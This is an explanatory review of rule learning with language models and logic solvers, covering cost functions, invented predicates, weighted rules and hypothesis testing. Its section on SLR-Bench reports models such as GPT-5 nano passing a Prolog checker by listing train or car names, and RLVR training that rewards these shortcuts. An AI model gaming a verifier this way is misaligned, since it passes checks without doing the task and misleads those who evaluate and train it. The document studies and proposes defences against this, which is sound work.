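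In *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, Hocquette and Cropper (2026) extended Popper to find the best program under each of seven cost functions and compared the results on more than 1,000 tasks. No cost function did best on every task. Description length and training error did best overall, but description length struggled when there were few positive examples. Minimizing a program's size sometimes improved generalization and sometimes made it worse, which is further evidence that shortness alone is a poor guide to whether a rule is right.

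Counting literals and errors also fails when all the examples are positive. If the shoe records included only suitable shoes, "every shoe is suitable" would have one literal and no errors. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*, avoid this by calculating the length in bits of a complete message. The message encodes the rule, then which of the cases the rule accepts and which of those it rejects are in the data, then the labels of those cases. A very general rule accepts so many cases that specifying the observed ones takes a long message.

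For example, suppose shoes vary in colour, material, style, price and comfort, with 720 possible combinations, of which 45 are formal and leather. Specifying nine observed shoes takes log₂ C(45,9), or about 30 bits, if the rule accepts only those 45, and about 67 bits if it accepts all 720. Stating the two extra conditions takes fewer than 10 bits, so the narrower rule gives the shorter total description. Bayes' theorem favoured the multiples of ten over the even numbers for the same reason.

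On 30 standard tasks, with or without added noise, Sharma and colleagues found no significant difference between this method and the simple cost. But when used with a practical search method, it raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases) by 9.2 points with only positive examples and by 25.9 points with only negative ones. The simple cost is therefore good enough for balanced data, but the longer calculation is worth doing when one kind of example is missing.

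### Language models that choose the vocabulary

MaxSynth needs a list of relations, such as formal and leather, and facts that use them, so it can't work directly from a description of a shoe. In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2026) use language models to supply the relations and the facts. This partly reverses the usual roles, because the solver both proposes and checks the rules, while the language model proposes the vocabulary for writing them.

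One model, the Actor, reads a few labelled descriptions and drafts the list of relations. A second, the Critic, looks for missing, redundant or irrelevant ones, while a program checks the format. They revise the list for up to five rounds. A third model translates every description into facts, and MaxSynth then searches for the rules.

Yang, Wu and Yue tested the system on two artificial tasks, each with 100 examples and 10% of the training labels flipped. One task was about business shoes. The other, Zendo, used scenes of coloured pieces, and a rule might require a small blue piece touching a red one. They compared the system with Qiu and colleagues' refinement loop and with HypoGeniC, which keeps a bank of hypotheses in English and adds new ones when the existing ones lead to wrong predictions.

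| Method | Shoes: accuracy | Zendo: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary from language models, rules from MaxSynth | 88–88% | 77–81% |
| Refinement loop | 95–98% | 47–60% |
| HypoGeniC | 52–83% | 47–73% |

The ranges cover four language models, except that the refinement loop failed completely with one of them. MaxSynth did best on Zendo, where the rules concern relations between pieces, but the refinement loop was better on shoes. MaxSynth's results depended much less on which language model supplied the vocabulary.

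With 20% of the training labels flipped, MaxSynth and the refinement loop scored lower than with clean labels but still higher than HypoGeniC, whose scores changed little. The noise must have led the systems to the wrong rules, because the test labels were clean and the true rules would have scored 100%. Yang, Wu and Yue say the decline is to be expected because even the true rules can't reproduce noisy labels, but that can't explain lower scores on clean test labels.

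MaxSynth tolerates wrong labels, but it assumes that the background facts are true, and in this system a language model writes them. The descriptions came from fixed sentence templates, which are easy to translate. Given ordinary prose, a model might record a synthetic leather shoe as leather, and the solver's objective does not account for that kind of mistake.

### Inventing relations that the data don't state

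The Actor mostly names properties that the descriptions mention, but some rules need a relation that no description states, such as two cards having the same rank. Finding such a relation is called *predicate invention*, and *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do it.

They tested it on nine kinds of poker hand, from one pair to a royal flush. To stop the models from recalling the rules of poker, they disguised each hand as a train, with cards as cars, suits as shapes and ranks as load numbers. The language model receives five positive and two negative examples and writes new relations in Prolog. Prolog runs each relation on further examples and returns the results for positive and negative cases side by side. The model can revise its relations for up to three rounds. Then Aleph, an older rule-learning system, searches for a rule that uses them.

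In one run on one pair, the model first proposed a relation for cards of the same suit. Prolog's results showed that this relation also held for negative examples. The model then wrote a relation that listed each hand's suits and ranks, which made the repeated ranks in the positive examples easy to see. Besides passing or failing a relation, this check helps the model find a useful one.

| Method | Success rate |
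|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0% |
| Invented relations, unchecked | 58% |
| Invented relations, checked by the language model | 73% |
| Invented relations, checked by Prolog | 80% |
| Checked by Prolog, without relations from earlier tasks | 67% |

The last four rows are averages over seven language models. The zero for Aleph is a little misleading. Aleph could not learn one pair because it lacked a relation for two cards being different, which a person could have supplied in one line. The experiment shows that a language model can identify such a missing relation.

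In the bottom row, adding earlier relations to the vocabulary raised success on straight flushes by 31 points, because the model could combine "all the same suit" with "consecutive ranks". But it lowered success on plain flushes by 9 points, probably because the extra relations distracted the model.

One of the learned programs shows that a real exception can be hard to tell from noise. The model's relation for consecutive ranks missed the straight that runs from ten to ace, so Aleph added a separate 11-literal rule for it. Under MaxSynth's scoring, that rule would be worth adding only if it covered at least 12 straights in the data. Only about one straight in ten runs from ten to ace, so the data would need to contain around 120 straights.

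The rule for one pair is that the hand contains a repeated rank. A full house also satisfies this rule, but the negative examples for each kind of hand came only from lower-ranked hands, so no example in the data contradicted it.

### Giving each rule a weight

Many useful rules have too many exceptions for a logic program. For example, reviews full of superlatives are more likely to be fake, but many are genuine. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps such rules and estimates a weight for each.

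A language model reads some labelled examples and writes five rules in English. It then applies each rule to every training example and records +1 if the rule predicts a positive label, −1 if it predicts a negative one, and 0 if it doesn't apply. Coverage here is the share of examples where the result isn't 0, whether or not the prediction is right. The system discards rules with coverage below 20%, but unlike Zhu and colleagues' library, it sets no minimum confidence. Instead, it fits a logistic regression, which gives the probability of a positive label as

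P(positive) = σ(b + β₁z₁ + … + βₘzₘ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Here zⱼ is the result of rule j, βⱼ is its weight, and b is a constant. The fit includes a penalty of λ(αΣ|βⱼ| + (1−α)Σβⱼ²/2), which discourages large weights. The first term also sets some weights to exactly zero, which removes those rules.

Suppose three rules for spotting fake hotel reviews have the following weights, and b is zero.

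| Rule | Weight | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many superlatives suggest a fake | 0.8 | +1 | +1 |
| Naming travel companions suggests a fake | 0.3 | +1 | +1 |
| Details of the room suggest a genuine review | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Probability of a fake | | 40% | 75% |

A majority vote would call both reviews fake. The regression calls review A genuine because the rule about room details outweighs the other two.

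Fitting the weights together also prevents double counting. If fakes and genuine reviews are equally common, a rule that is right 70% of the time, whichever label it predicts, should have a weight of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the language model writes the same rule twice in different words, scoring the versions separately would give each a weight of 0.85 and raise the predicted probability from 70% to 84% without any new evidence. The regression instead divides the weight between them.

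By the same formula, a rule that is right only 30% of the time gets a weight of about −0.85. It is as useful for prediction as the 70% rule, but only because the regression reverses it. Anyone who reads the list of rules without checking the signs of the weights would learn the opposite of what the data show.

After each fit, the language model receives the 20 examples with the largest errors and writes five more rules. The system keeps at most ten rules, ranked by their individual accuracy, so it can lose a rule that is useful only in combination with others. A more serious problem is that mislabelled examples tend to have large errors. If a tenth of the 200 training labels were wrong, all 20 examples in a round could be mislabelled, and the model could write all five new rules to fit wrong labels.

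RLIE's main experiment used GPT-4o-mini on six tasks, such as detecting deceptive reviews and predicting which of two headlines attracts more readers. Yang, Xu and colleagues compared the regression with prompts that gave the same rules to the language model and asked it for a prediction.

| Who makes the prediction | Reviews | Headlines | Retweets | Average of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
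| Regression | 71.0% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 64.9% |
| Language model with the rules | 65.2% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 61.3% |
| ...and their weights | 64.7% | 61.9% | 62.2% | 61.8% |
| ...and the regression's prediction | 64.7% | 65.3% | 60.2% | 62.5% |

The last row is the most surprising because the language model could have matched the regression by copying its prediction, but it gave a different answer often enough to do worse. The regression was more accurate than the rules-only prompt on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, predicting citations, the prompt led by one point, which is less than the variation between runs. The version of *RLIE* presented at the 2026 ICML conference tested several language models and again found that putting the rules in a prompt gave mixed results and often hurt performance.

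However, more rules weren't always better. Qiu and colleagues' loop, which refines a single rule, beat RLIE on two of the six tasks. On one of these, detecting stress in social media posts, it won by almost 6 points.

### Forgiving errors in only one direction

Some errors are much worse than others. Suppose an agent in a simulated house uses rules to avoid actions that won't work. If the rules allow an action that fails, the agent wastes a step. If they block one that would have worked, the agent may not be able to finish its task, and it won't discover the mistake because it never tries the action.

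*Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system for agents built around this difference. An agent first attempts 50 training tasks, and the system records which actions the environment accepted or rejected. A language model compares the two groups, describes why actions failed, and turns each explanation into a Python function that can block an action and suggest a correction. The system then discards any rule that blocks even one action known to work. From the remaining rules, it repeatedly picks the one that explains the most failures not yet covered. It stops when it reaches a limit on the number of rules or when another rule would add too little.

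The next table shows this choice for eight failed actions. The last three columns show how many still-uncovered failures each rule would cover, with the chosen rule in bold.

| Rule | Failures blocked | Working actions blocked | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the fridge | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | discarded | | |
| Go to a place before using anything there | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | **4** | | |
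| Open a container before using it | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hold an object before putting it down | 5, 6 | 0 | 2 | **2** | |
| Carry only one object at a time | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The fridge rule blocks the most failures, but the system discards it because it also blocks two actions that worked. After three rounds, the chosen rules cover seven failures, and no remaining rule covers the eighth.

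The rule about opening containers is correct and explains three failures, but the system never picks it, because other rules happen to cover the same three. In failure 5, for instance, the agent stood in front of the closed fridge and tried to put in a mug it wasn't holding. If it later tries again with the mug in its hand and the fridge still closed, none of the chosen rules will stop it. Running another Python function takes almost no compute, so keeping such a rule would usually be safer.

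The strict half of the test, which rejects a rule after one counterexample, depends on accurate records. If 2% of failed actions were recorded as successes, a correct rule that blocks 30 failed actions would have only a 55% chance of passing (0.98³⁰), while one that blocks 3 would have a 94% chance. The most useful rules would therefore be the most likely to be rejected. This risk is small in a simulator that reports rejected actions clearly, but it would be considerable with human labels.

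The test also provides little evidence about rules for rare actions. A rule that wrongly blocks 5% of attempts to heat food has a 36% chance of passing if the records contain only 20 successful attempts.

The full system, which also uses plans from earlier successes, completed 94.8% of 134 household tasks with GPT-4o. Without the rules, it completed 85.8%, and the share of invalid actions rose from 11.8% to 26.3%. Wen and colleagues also tried putting the rules in the prompt instead of running them as code. On 50 tasks, the agent completed 47 with the rules as code, 44 with no rules and 42 with the rules in the prompt. These differences are small, but they are consistent with RLIE's finding that a language model is better at writing rules than at combining them.

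### Rules that language models infer from noisy examples

Language models can also infer rules directly from noisy examples, without a solver or a regression to combine them. *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on list functions, simple ciphers and addition in unusual bases. For each task, the model saw ten examples, was warned that some might be wrong, and wrote a Python function. The function counted as correct only if it gave the right output on all ten clean test cases.

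On list functions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 39.9% with clean examples to 36.9%, 31.9% and 26.1% when one, two and three of the ten examples were wrong. On the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 75.3% with one wrong example. Noise is unlikely to help a model find a rule, so the rise suggests that the models' success is partly luck.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in which tasks a model solves. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 65 of 100 tasks on another cipher, Atbash, both with clean examples and with one wrong example in ten. But with the wrong examples, it failed 15 tasks it had solved with clean ones and solved 15 it had failed. Li, Wang and colleagues call the share of tasks with the same result a consistency score, which was 70% here. On 250 list function tasks, the score was 87.6%, as the model failed 25 tasks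 it had solved with clean examples and solved 6 it had failed.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of noise, since a model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Comparing two runs on clean examples would show how much of the instability comes from the noise.

Li, Wang and colleagues' own method, Sample-steered Rule Refinement, has the model propose rules from several random subsets of the examples, as well as from the full set. If one example in ten is wrong, a random subset of five leaves it out half the time, so there is a 97% chance that at least one of five such subsets has no wrong examples. With three wrong examples in ten, the chance falls to 35%. The method then tests the rules on all ten examples and revises the best one, much like Qiu and colleagues' loop.

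When one example in ten was wrong, this method solved 57.2% of the list functions with GPT-4o, while a majority vote over several chains of thought solved 42.4%. Most of the gain came before any revision, since the best initial rule already solved 54.0%.

Revision is risky here because the right rule fails on the mislabelled example, so the system reports that example to the model as an error to fix. The right rule scores nine out of ten, and a version with an exception for the mislabelled example scores ten and replaces it. A lower pass mark would stop the search at nine, but setting it requires knowing roughly how many labels are wrong. Penalizing longer rules would also help, because an exception would then have to fit more additional examples than the number of conditions it adds.

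Feedback from a logic engine doesn't solve the problem either. In *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs*, Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas had models write Prolog rules and revise them up to three times after seeing their scores and errors. They graded the tasks' difficulty by how the rules depend on one another. In the simplest category, the rules form a chain, with each feeding into one other. In harder categories, a rule can feed into several others, have alternatives or refer to itself.

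The largest models were competitive with Popper overall, especially at higher noise levels, but none beat it on chains, the simplest category. Following a long series of relations seems to be harder for these models than handling a complicated set of rules. Noise lowered their scores most on the more complicated sets. In the category where a rule can feed into several others, GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.22 as the noise setting rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Missing data also increased with the noise setting, so wrong facts may not explain the whole drop.

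Even the score of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks. Datasets in that category averaged about 19 positive examples and 4 negative ones. If the test examples had similar proportions, a rule that accepted everything would have an F1 score of about 0.90.

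## Rules that pass the check without stating the pattern

The lookup table for the three lists of numbers passes any *extensional check*, which tests only whether a rule gives the right labels or outputs on the listed examples. Adding examples doesn't help by itself, because a proposer that can see them can add a row to the table for each one.

Changing a fitting rule's output for any unseen input gives another rule that fits, so lookup tables are only some of the rules that pass the check. When the labels are yes or no, we can count the rules that fit. Suppose every train has one car, which comes in one of five colours, and we have two examples: a train with a red car that goes east and a train with a blue car that goes west. Trains with green, yellow or white cars could each go either way, so 2³ = 8 rules fit both examples, and half of them predict that the green train goes east. If the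 cars also come in two lengths and with two types of wall, there are 20 kinds of train, and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules fit two examples. The examples provide no evidence about the other 18 kinds unless something besides fit makes some rules more credible than others.

### Models that listed the trains

The trains come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. For each task, a generator picks a hidden rule, such as "the train has a long car", creates random trains and uses the rule to label them eastbound or westbound. The model receives Prolog facts describing every train. It has to write a rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body" that is true of all the eastbound trains and false of all the westbound ones, with instructions to aim for the shortest such rule. The benchmark has 20 levels of difficulty, and the test set has 250 tasks from the five hardest.

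The judge, a Prolog program, checks only whether a rule labels the trains in the task correctly. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, April 2026) reported that some models had passed this kind of test by listing the eastbound trains. On one task, GPT-5 mini wrote "eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1)." and so on up to train9. Prolog treats anything it can't derive as false, so it also labels the omitted westbound trains correctly.

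GPT-5 produced a version that looks more like a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it contains car0_1 or any of several other named cars. Each car belongs to only one train, so naming a car identifies its train. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged the model to conceal the trick. A simpler explanation is that the prompt required a rule with a body, and listing trains by their cars meets that requirement.

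To detect rules that pass the check without stating the pattern, a second test checks each answer on an *isomorphic* task, which has the same structure but different names. A program renames every train and car but leaves the model's answer and attributes such as "red" and "short" unchanged. In a two-train example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. After renaming, the trains are t1 and t2.

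| Answer | train0 (red): east | train1 (blue): west | t1 (red): east | t2 (blue): west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A train with a red car is eastbound | east | west | east | west |
| train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound | east | west | **not east** | not east |

The red-car rule passes both times because it mentions no names. Any reasoning from facts about train0 to "train0 is eastbound" works equally well with t1 in its place. The list fails because it uses a name that no longer refers to any train. Helff and colleagues call an answer a *shortcut* if it passes the extensional check but fails this isomorphic one.

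The next table gives results for the 250 hard tasks. The last column is the sum of the two before it, and shows how each model would have scored if the extensional check were the only one.

| Model | Solved under the isomorphic check | Shortcuts | Passed the extensional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
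| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

An extensional check would have ranked GPT-5 nano first, although it solved only 3% of the tasks without a shortcut. (The leaderboard that Helff and colleagues published in *SLR* lists it at 2%, so their scoring there evidently gave no credit for the lists.)

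Shortcuts were much more common on difficult tasks, with about 40 across all models on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. They also became more common as GPT-5 mini reasoned for longer, even though its success rate on hard tasks rose from 8% to 44%. Among the hard tasks it didn't solve, the share with a shortcut rose from zero at low effort to 9% at medium and 42% at high effort. A model that has searched for a long time without finding a rule may return the list instead, which at least satisfies the conditions the prompt states as requirements.

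### Training against a weak verifier

Developers often train reasoning models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral, describes a version in which an answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward of the answers to the same problem.

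Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard train task. Seven are wrong rules that get a reward of 0, and one is a list of names that gets a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.125, so the list has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong rule has an advantage of −0.125. Training then makes lists more likely. If all eight answers were wrong rules, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. Lists therefore affect training most on tasks where the model almost never finds the real rule.

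*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a model can learn to exploit a verifier's mistakes from repeated rewards alone, without seeing the verifier's code. False acceptances are more dangerous in training than false rejections because they let the model earn rewards without solving the task.

Helff and colleagues tested this by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. The only difference was that one copy received its rewards from the extensional check and the other from the isomorphic check. Throughout both runs, the researchers scored the answers with both checks, on a scale with a maximum of 10.

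In the extensional run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the extensional score kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the isomorphic run, the gap stayed near zero. Only the verifier differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that the extensional check caused the shortcuts, at least for one model of this size.

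A weak verifier doesn't always have this effect. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, some training runs collapsed and others were barely affected. One judge could be fooled by phrases that typically open a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the outputs from a model trained with it became just "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs collapsed, and 88% of the false positives were empty outputs. But in a study of unit tests that accepted some wrong programs, the reward rose by 8.37 points while accuracy on held-out problems stayed about the same.

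The difference arises partly because a model can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it by chance. In controlled arithmetic tasks, the damage depended on the product of how often the model used the trick at the start and how much the trick improved its reward. This may explain why the gap in the train experiment took 250 steps to appear.

Watching the rewards during training won't reveal the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that even a complete record of the prompts, answers, verdicts and model parameters can't show which accepted answers are right if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. The record would be the same whether or not lists of names count as right answers. Somebody has to add a different test, such as renaming, or read the answers.

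Another option is to train on the rules themselves, which leaves no check to exploit. Helff and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce the hidden rules of SLR-Bench. Its accuracy rose from 7% to 54% on the second-easiest group of levels and from 0% to 5% on the hardest. This method works only when the trainer already has the rule.

### Does this training explain the lists?

Helff and colleagues' results don't support their broad conclusion that shortcuts are specific to reasoning models trained with RLVR. OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B produced no shortcuts on the benchmark's 1,000 test tasks, although *Olmo 3* (2025) confirms that RLVR was the last stage of their training. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, produced 13. Helff and colleagues infer that longer optimization brings out the shortcuts. This is plausible and fits their training experiment, but the comparison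 involves only one pair of models.

The comparison group is also doubtful. Helff and colleagues classify three Ministral 3 models as reasoning models trained without RLVR, and none of the three produced a shortcut. But according to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral trained all its Ministral reasoning models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, following the Magistral recipe. *Magistral* explains that the rewards in this recipe come from comparing mathematical answers with known ones and running programs on tests, which is RLVR. The three models are therefore evidence against the conclusion, but weak evidence, because only 47% to 61% of their answers were valid Prolog.

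With the Ministral models reclassified, the comparison includes six open models with documented RLVR training, and only one of them produced any shortcuts, on 1.3% of its tasks. All the other shortcuts came from GPT-5 models, and GPT-5 nano produced about three quarters of the total. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained these models. The models that were probably trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o, also wrote far less before answering, so their lack of shortcuts could be partly due to shorter reasoning.

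The training experiment shows that RLVR can teach a model to list trains when the verifier rewards lists, but nobody has shown that GPT-5 nano learned to do it that way. Helff and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one domain. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports a related habit on science benchmarks, where models guess an answer and check that it works instead of deriving it. It too suggests RLVR as the cause, but states that this is a conjecture.

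### What each defence catches

Renaming detects only rules that depend on names. Consider four trains whose hidden rule is that a train with a red car goes east:

| Train | Cars | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train1 | long red, short blue | east |
| train2 | long green, short red | east |
| train3 | short blue, short green | west |
| train4 | short green | west |

Four candidate rules fit all the labels. The next table shows what happens to each under four defences. The new train has a single short red car and goes east. Length is the number of literals when the rule is written in Prolog.

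| A train goes east if... | Renaming | Language without names | New train | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is train1 or train2 | fails | barred | fails | 2 |
| it has a long red and a short blue car, or a long green and a short red car | passes | allowed | fails | 14 |
| it has a long car | passes | allowed | fails | 3 |
| it has a red car | passes | allowed | passes | 3 |

The candidate with 14 literals is also a lookup table, but it identifies the trains by their descriptions instead of their names, so it survives renaming. The long-car rule survives too. A careful person could propose it in good faith, because length happens to coincide with direction in these four trains.

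The figures for "solved under the isomorphic check" may therefore include rules like these two, which fit the listed trains but fail on others. In the tests on logical formulas in small worlds, most formulas that fitted the given worlds failed on new ones. A test on new trains would have been stricter and easy to run, because the generator behind SLR-Bench has the hidden rule and could label any number of new trains.

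Held-out examples eliminate the most bad rules, but only if the rules disagree about them. A new train with one short white car would eliminate none, since all four candidates classify it as westbound. If each new train has one car, in one of five colours and two lengths, the long-car and red-car rules disagree on five of the ten possible kinds, so five randomly chosen trains would expose the long-car rule about 97% of the time. But a rule that is wrong on only 1% of new trains has a 61% chance of passing 50 of them.

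The examples used to check a rule must also be new. *Dr. Boot* (2025) describes a set of programming problems in which many hidden tests were equivalent to examples in the prompt. In 89 of 1,951 problems they matched exactly, and many others differed only in format. A program that copied the visible answers would have passed, and models trained with access to those examples did overfit to them.

A preference for short rules is an unreliable defence when there are few examples. It eliminates the 14-literal table, but it favours the list of names over the correct rule, because stating two facts takes two literals and the red-car rule takes three. The list becomes longer than the rule once there are four eastbound trains. The preference also doesn't separate a rule about a red car from one about a long car.

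Barring names from the rule language is the simplest defence. A checker can reject any answer that contains "train0" or "car0_1" without running it, which would have caught both kinds of list that Helff and colleagues describe. On SLR-Bench, this would have nearly the same effect as renaming. The two differ when rules are ordinary programs, which can use a name without containing it. For instance, a program might read the number in each train's name and classify even-numbered trains as eastbound. Renaming would usually expose this because it tests the program's behaviour rather than its text. Banning names is a mistake when the correct rule must refer to a particular individual, as in a rule about trains that stop at one particular station.

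Unlike held-out examples, renaming needs no new labels, because t1 must go in the same direction as train0. But someone has to know in advance which changes leave the answer the same. This is obvious for the trains' names but not for the three lists, where the numbers are the data. Adding 10 to each number, for example, would change [3,5,8] → 3 to [13,15,18] → 13. The lookup table would fail this test and the first-item rule would pass. But "return the largest item that divides 6" also fits all three original lists. If that were the true rule, 13 would be the wrong output, since none of the new numbers divides 6, and the test would reject a correct rule.

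### Choosing a test that separates the rules

Someone who can obtain new labels can choose an input on which the surviving rules disagree, as Chan and Cotterell's system does, instead of drawing one at random. SLR-Bench does something similar in its five easiest levels, where Helff and colleagues pair each eastbound train with a westbound one that differs only in what the hidden rule mentions. If the two trains differ only in the colour of a car, a rule about long cars gives both the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them.

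When several rules survive, *expected information gain* measures how useful a test is likely to be. It is the average amount by which the result will reduce uncertainty about which rule is right, in bits. If each rule makes a definite yes-or-no prediction, and the rules that predict "yes" have a combined probability of p, the gain is

−p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

It is highest, at one bit, when p is one half, and it is zero when all the rules agree. Suppose the red-car rule has a probability of 50%, the long-car rule 40% and the 14-literal table 10%.

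| New train | Red-car rule | Long-car rule | Table | Probability of east | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short red car | east | west | west | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| One long green car | west | east | west | 40% | 0.97 bits |
| One long red car | east | east | west | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| One short white car | west | west | west | 0% | 0 bits |

The short red car is the best choice. If the train goes east, only the red-car rule is left. If it goes west, the long-car rule has a probability of 80% and the table has a probability of 20%. The long green car would then decide between them.

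The calculation covers only the rules already in the pool. If the short white car went east, that would refute all three rules at once and be the most important discovery. But the formula gives no value to testing that car, because every rule in the pool excludes this result. So it makes sense to test some cases where all the candidates agree, particularly if the proposer might have missed the right rule.

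In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring experiments by the information they provide. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to rules that a language model proposes. The system kept a small pool of rules in English, each with a probability, and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite those that explained the results worst. The model also suggested experiments to support or refute each rule, and the system carried out the one with the highest expected information gain. They tested it on Zendo, where the player sees one scene of coloured blocks that fits the hidden rule, builds seven more to test, and then classifies eight new scenes, of which guessing would get four right on average.

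| How the system chose its experiments | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|
| The language model's own choice | 4.72 |
| At random | 5.84 |
| Highest expected gain, from the model's suggestions | 6.55 |
| Highest expected gain, from random suggestions | 6.55 |

When the language model chose the tests itself, it did worse than random selection. The scenes it suggested were also no better than random ones when the formula picked the best of ten. The model was useful for proposing rules, and the formula for choosing tests. People playing the same games averaged 5.26.

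### Tests that could refute the current rule

Newer models often choose their own tests. Studies of how well they do this build on Wason's 2-4-6 puzzle, in which the hidden rule is "any increasing sequence". The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that which tests can refute a proposed rule depends on how that rule relates to the hidden one.

| Current rule | Relation to the hidden rule | A test that would refute it |
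|---|---|---|
| Even numbers increasing by two | too narrow | 1, 2, 3 (breaks the current rule but fits the hidden one) |
| Any three numbers | too broad | 6, 4, 2 (fits the current rule but not the hidden one) |
| Three even numbers | partly overlapping | either of these |

Testing cases that fit a rule is therefore not always a mistake, but it can never refute a rule that is too narrow. A proposer that generalizes from a few similar examples tends to write narrow rules. The long-car rule partly overlaps the red-car rule, so the long-car rule could be refuted by either a long green car, which fits it, or a short red car, which doesn't.

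In the category games of Bertolazzi and colleagues, almost every model's current rule was too narrow on more than half the turns, as the design intended. Tests conclusively refuted the current rule on 59% of turns for GPT-OSS-20B, 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18% for Llama-4-Maverick. Models that more often tested cases fitting their own rule obtained fewer refutations (a rank correlation of −0.94 across 12 models).

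A correlation across models can't show that better tests cause success, because stronger models may do everything better. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence by changing how the same models choose their tests. They gave 11 models number puzzles like Wason's, with up to 45 tests each. In one condition, they prompted the model to pick a property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. By the same method, a model that had just tested a long red car would try a short red one. In another, the model had to describe two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't.

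The prompts reportedly raised the share of rules discovered from 42% to 56% on average. The individual results show that these averages cover only the six models that reasoned before answering. Among the five that didn't, the success rate was about 19% without either prompt, 25% with the prompt about opposites, and 13% with the two-rule prompt. Choosing an informative test helps only if the model can work out what the result implies.

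Better testing doesn't fully explain success. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, the model discovered 41% of the rules instead of 33%, although the ratio of tests that contradicted its current guess to tests that agreed with it fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses.

### Repeated tests with a limit on false acceptances

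Hypotheses about the natural world rarely allow such clean tests, because a result can arise by chance. Repeating tests makes this worse. If a hypothesis is false and each of five independent tests has a 10% chance of supporting it anyway, at least one will do so 41% of the time. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that limits this risk. (It has no connection with the logic system Popper, except that both take their name from Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute its hypotheses.)

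Suppose the hypothesis is that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. POPPER tries to refute the *null hypothesis* that ZAP70 has no such role. A language model designs a test of something that should hold if the null hypothesis is true. Another model call checks whether the test is relevant, and an agent writes and executes code to run the test on existing data. The result is a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.

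POPPER then converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The formula is e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The figures below correspond to κ = ½, which gives e = 0.5/√p. The system multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest tolerable rate of false acceptance. If α is 10%, the product has to reach 10.

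| Test for ZAP70 | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do its proteins physically interact with those of the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity correlate with that pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that change its activity also affect the pathway? | no result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants of it go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

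(The published total implies that the system counted the failed third test as 0.5.) The method works like a series of fair bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, someone who starts with $1 and stakes everything on each bet will end with at most $1 on average, and their chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten, no matter when they stop. POPPER can therefore keep testing until the evidence is strong enough, a practice that would make ordinary p-values misleading.

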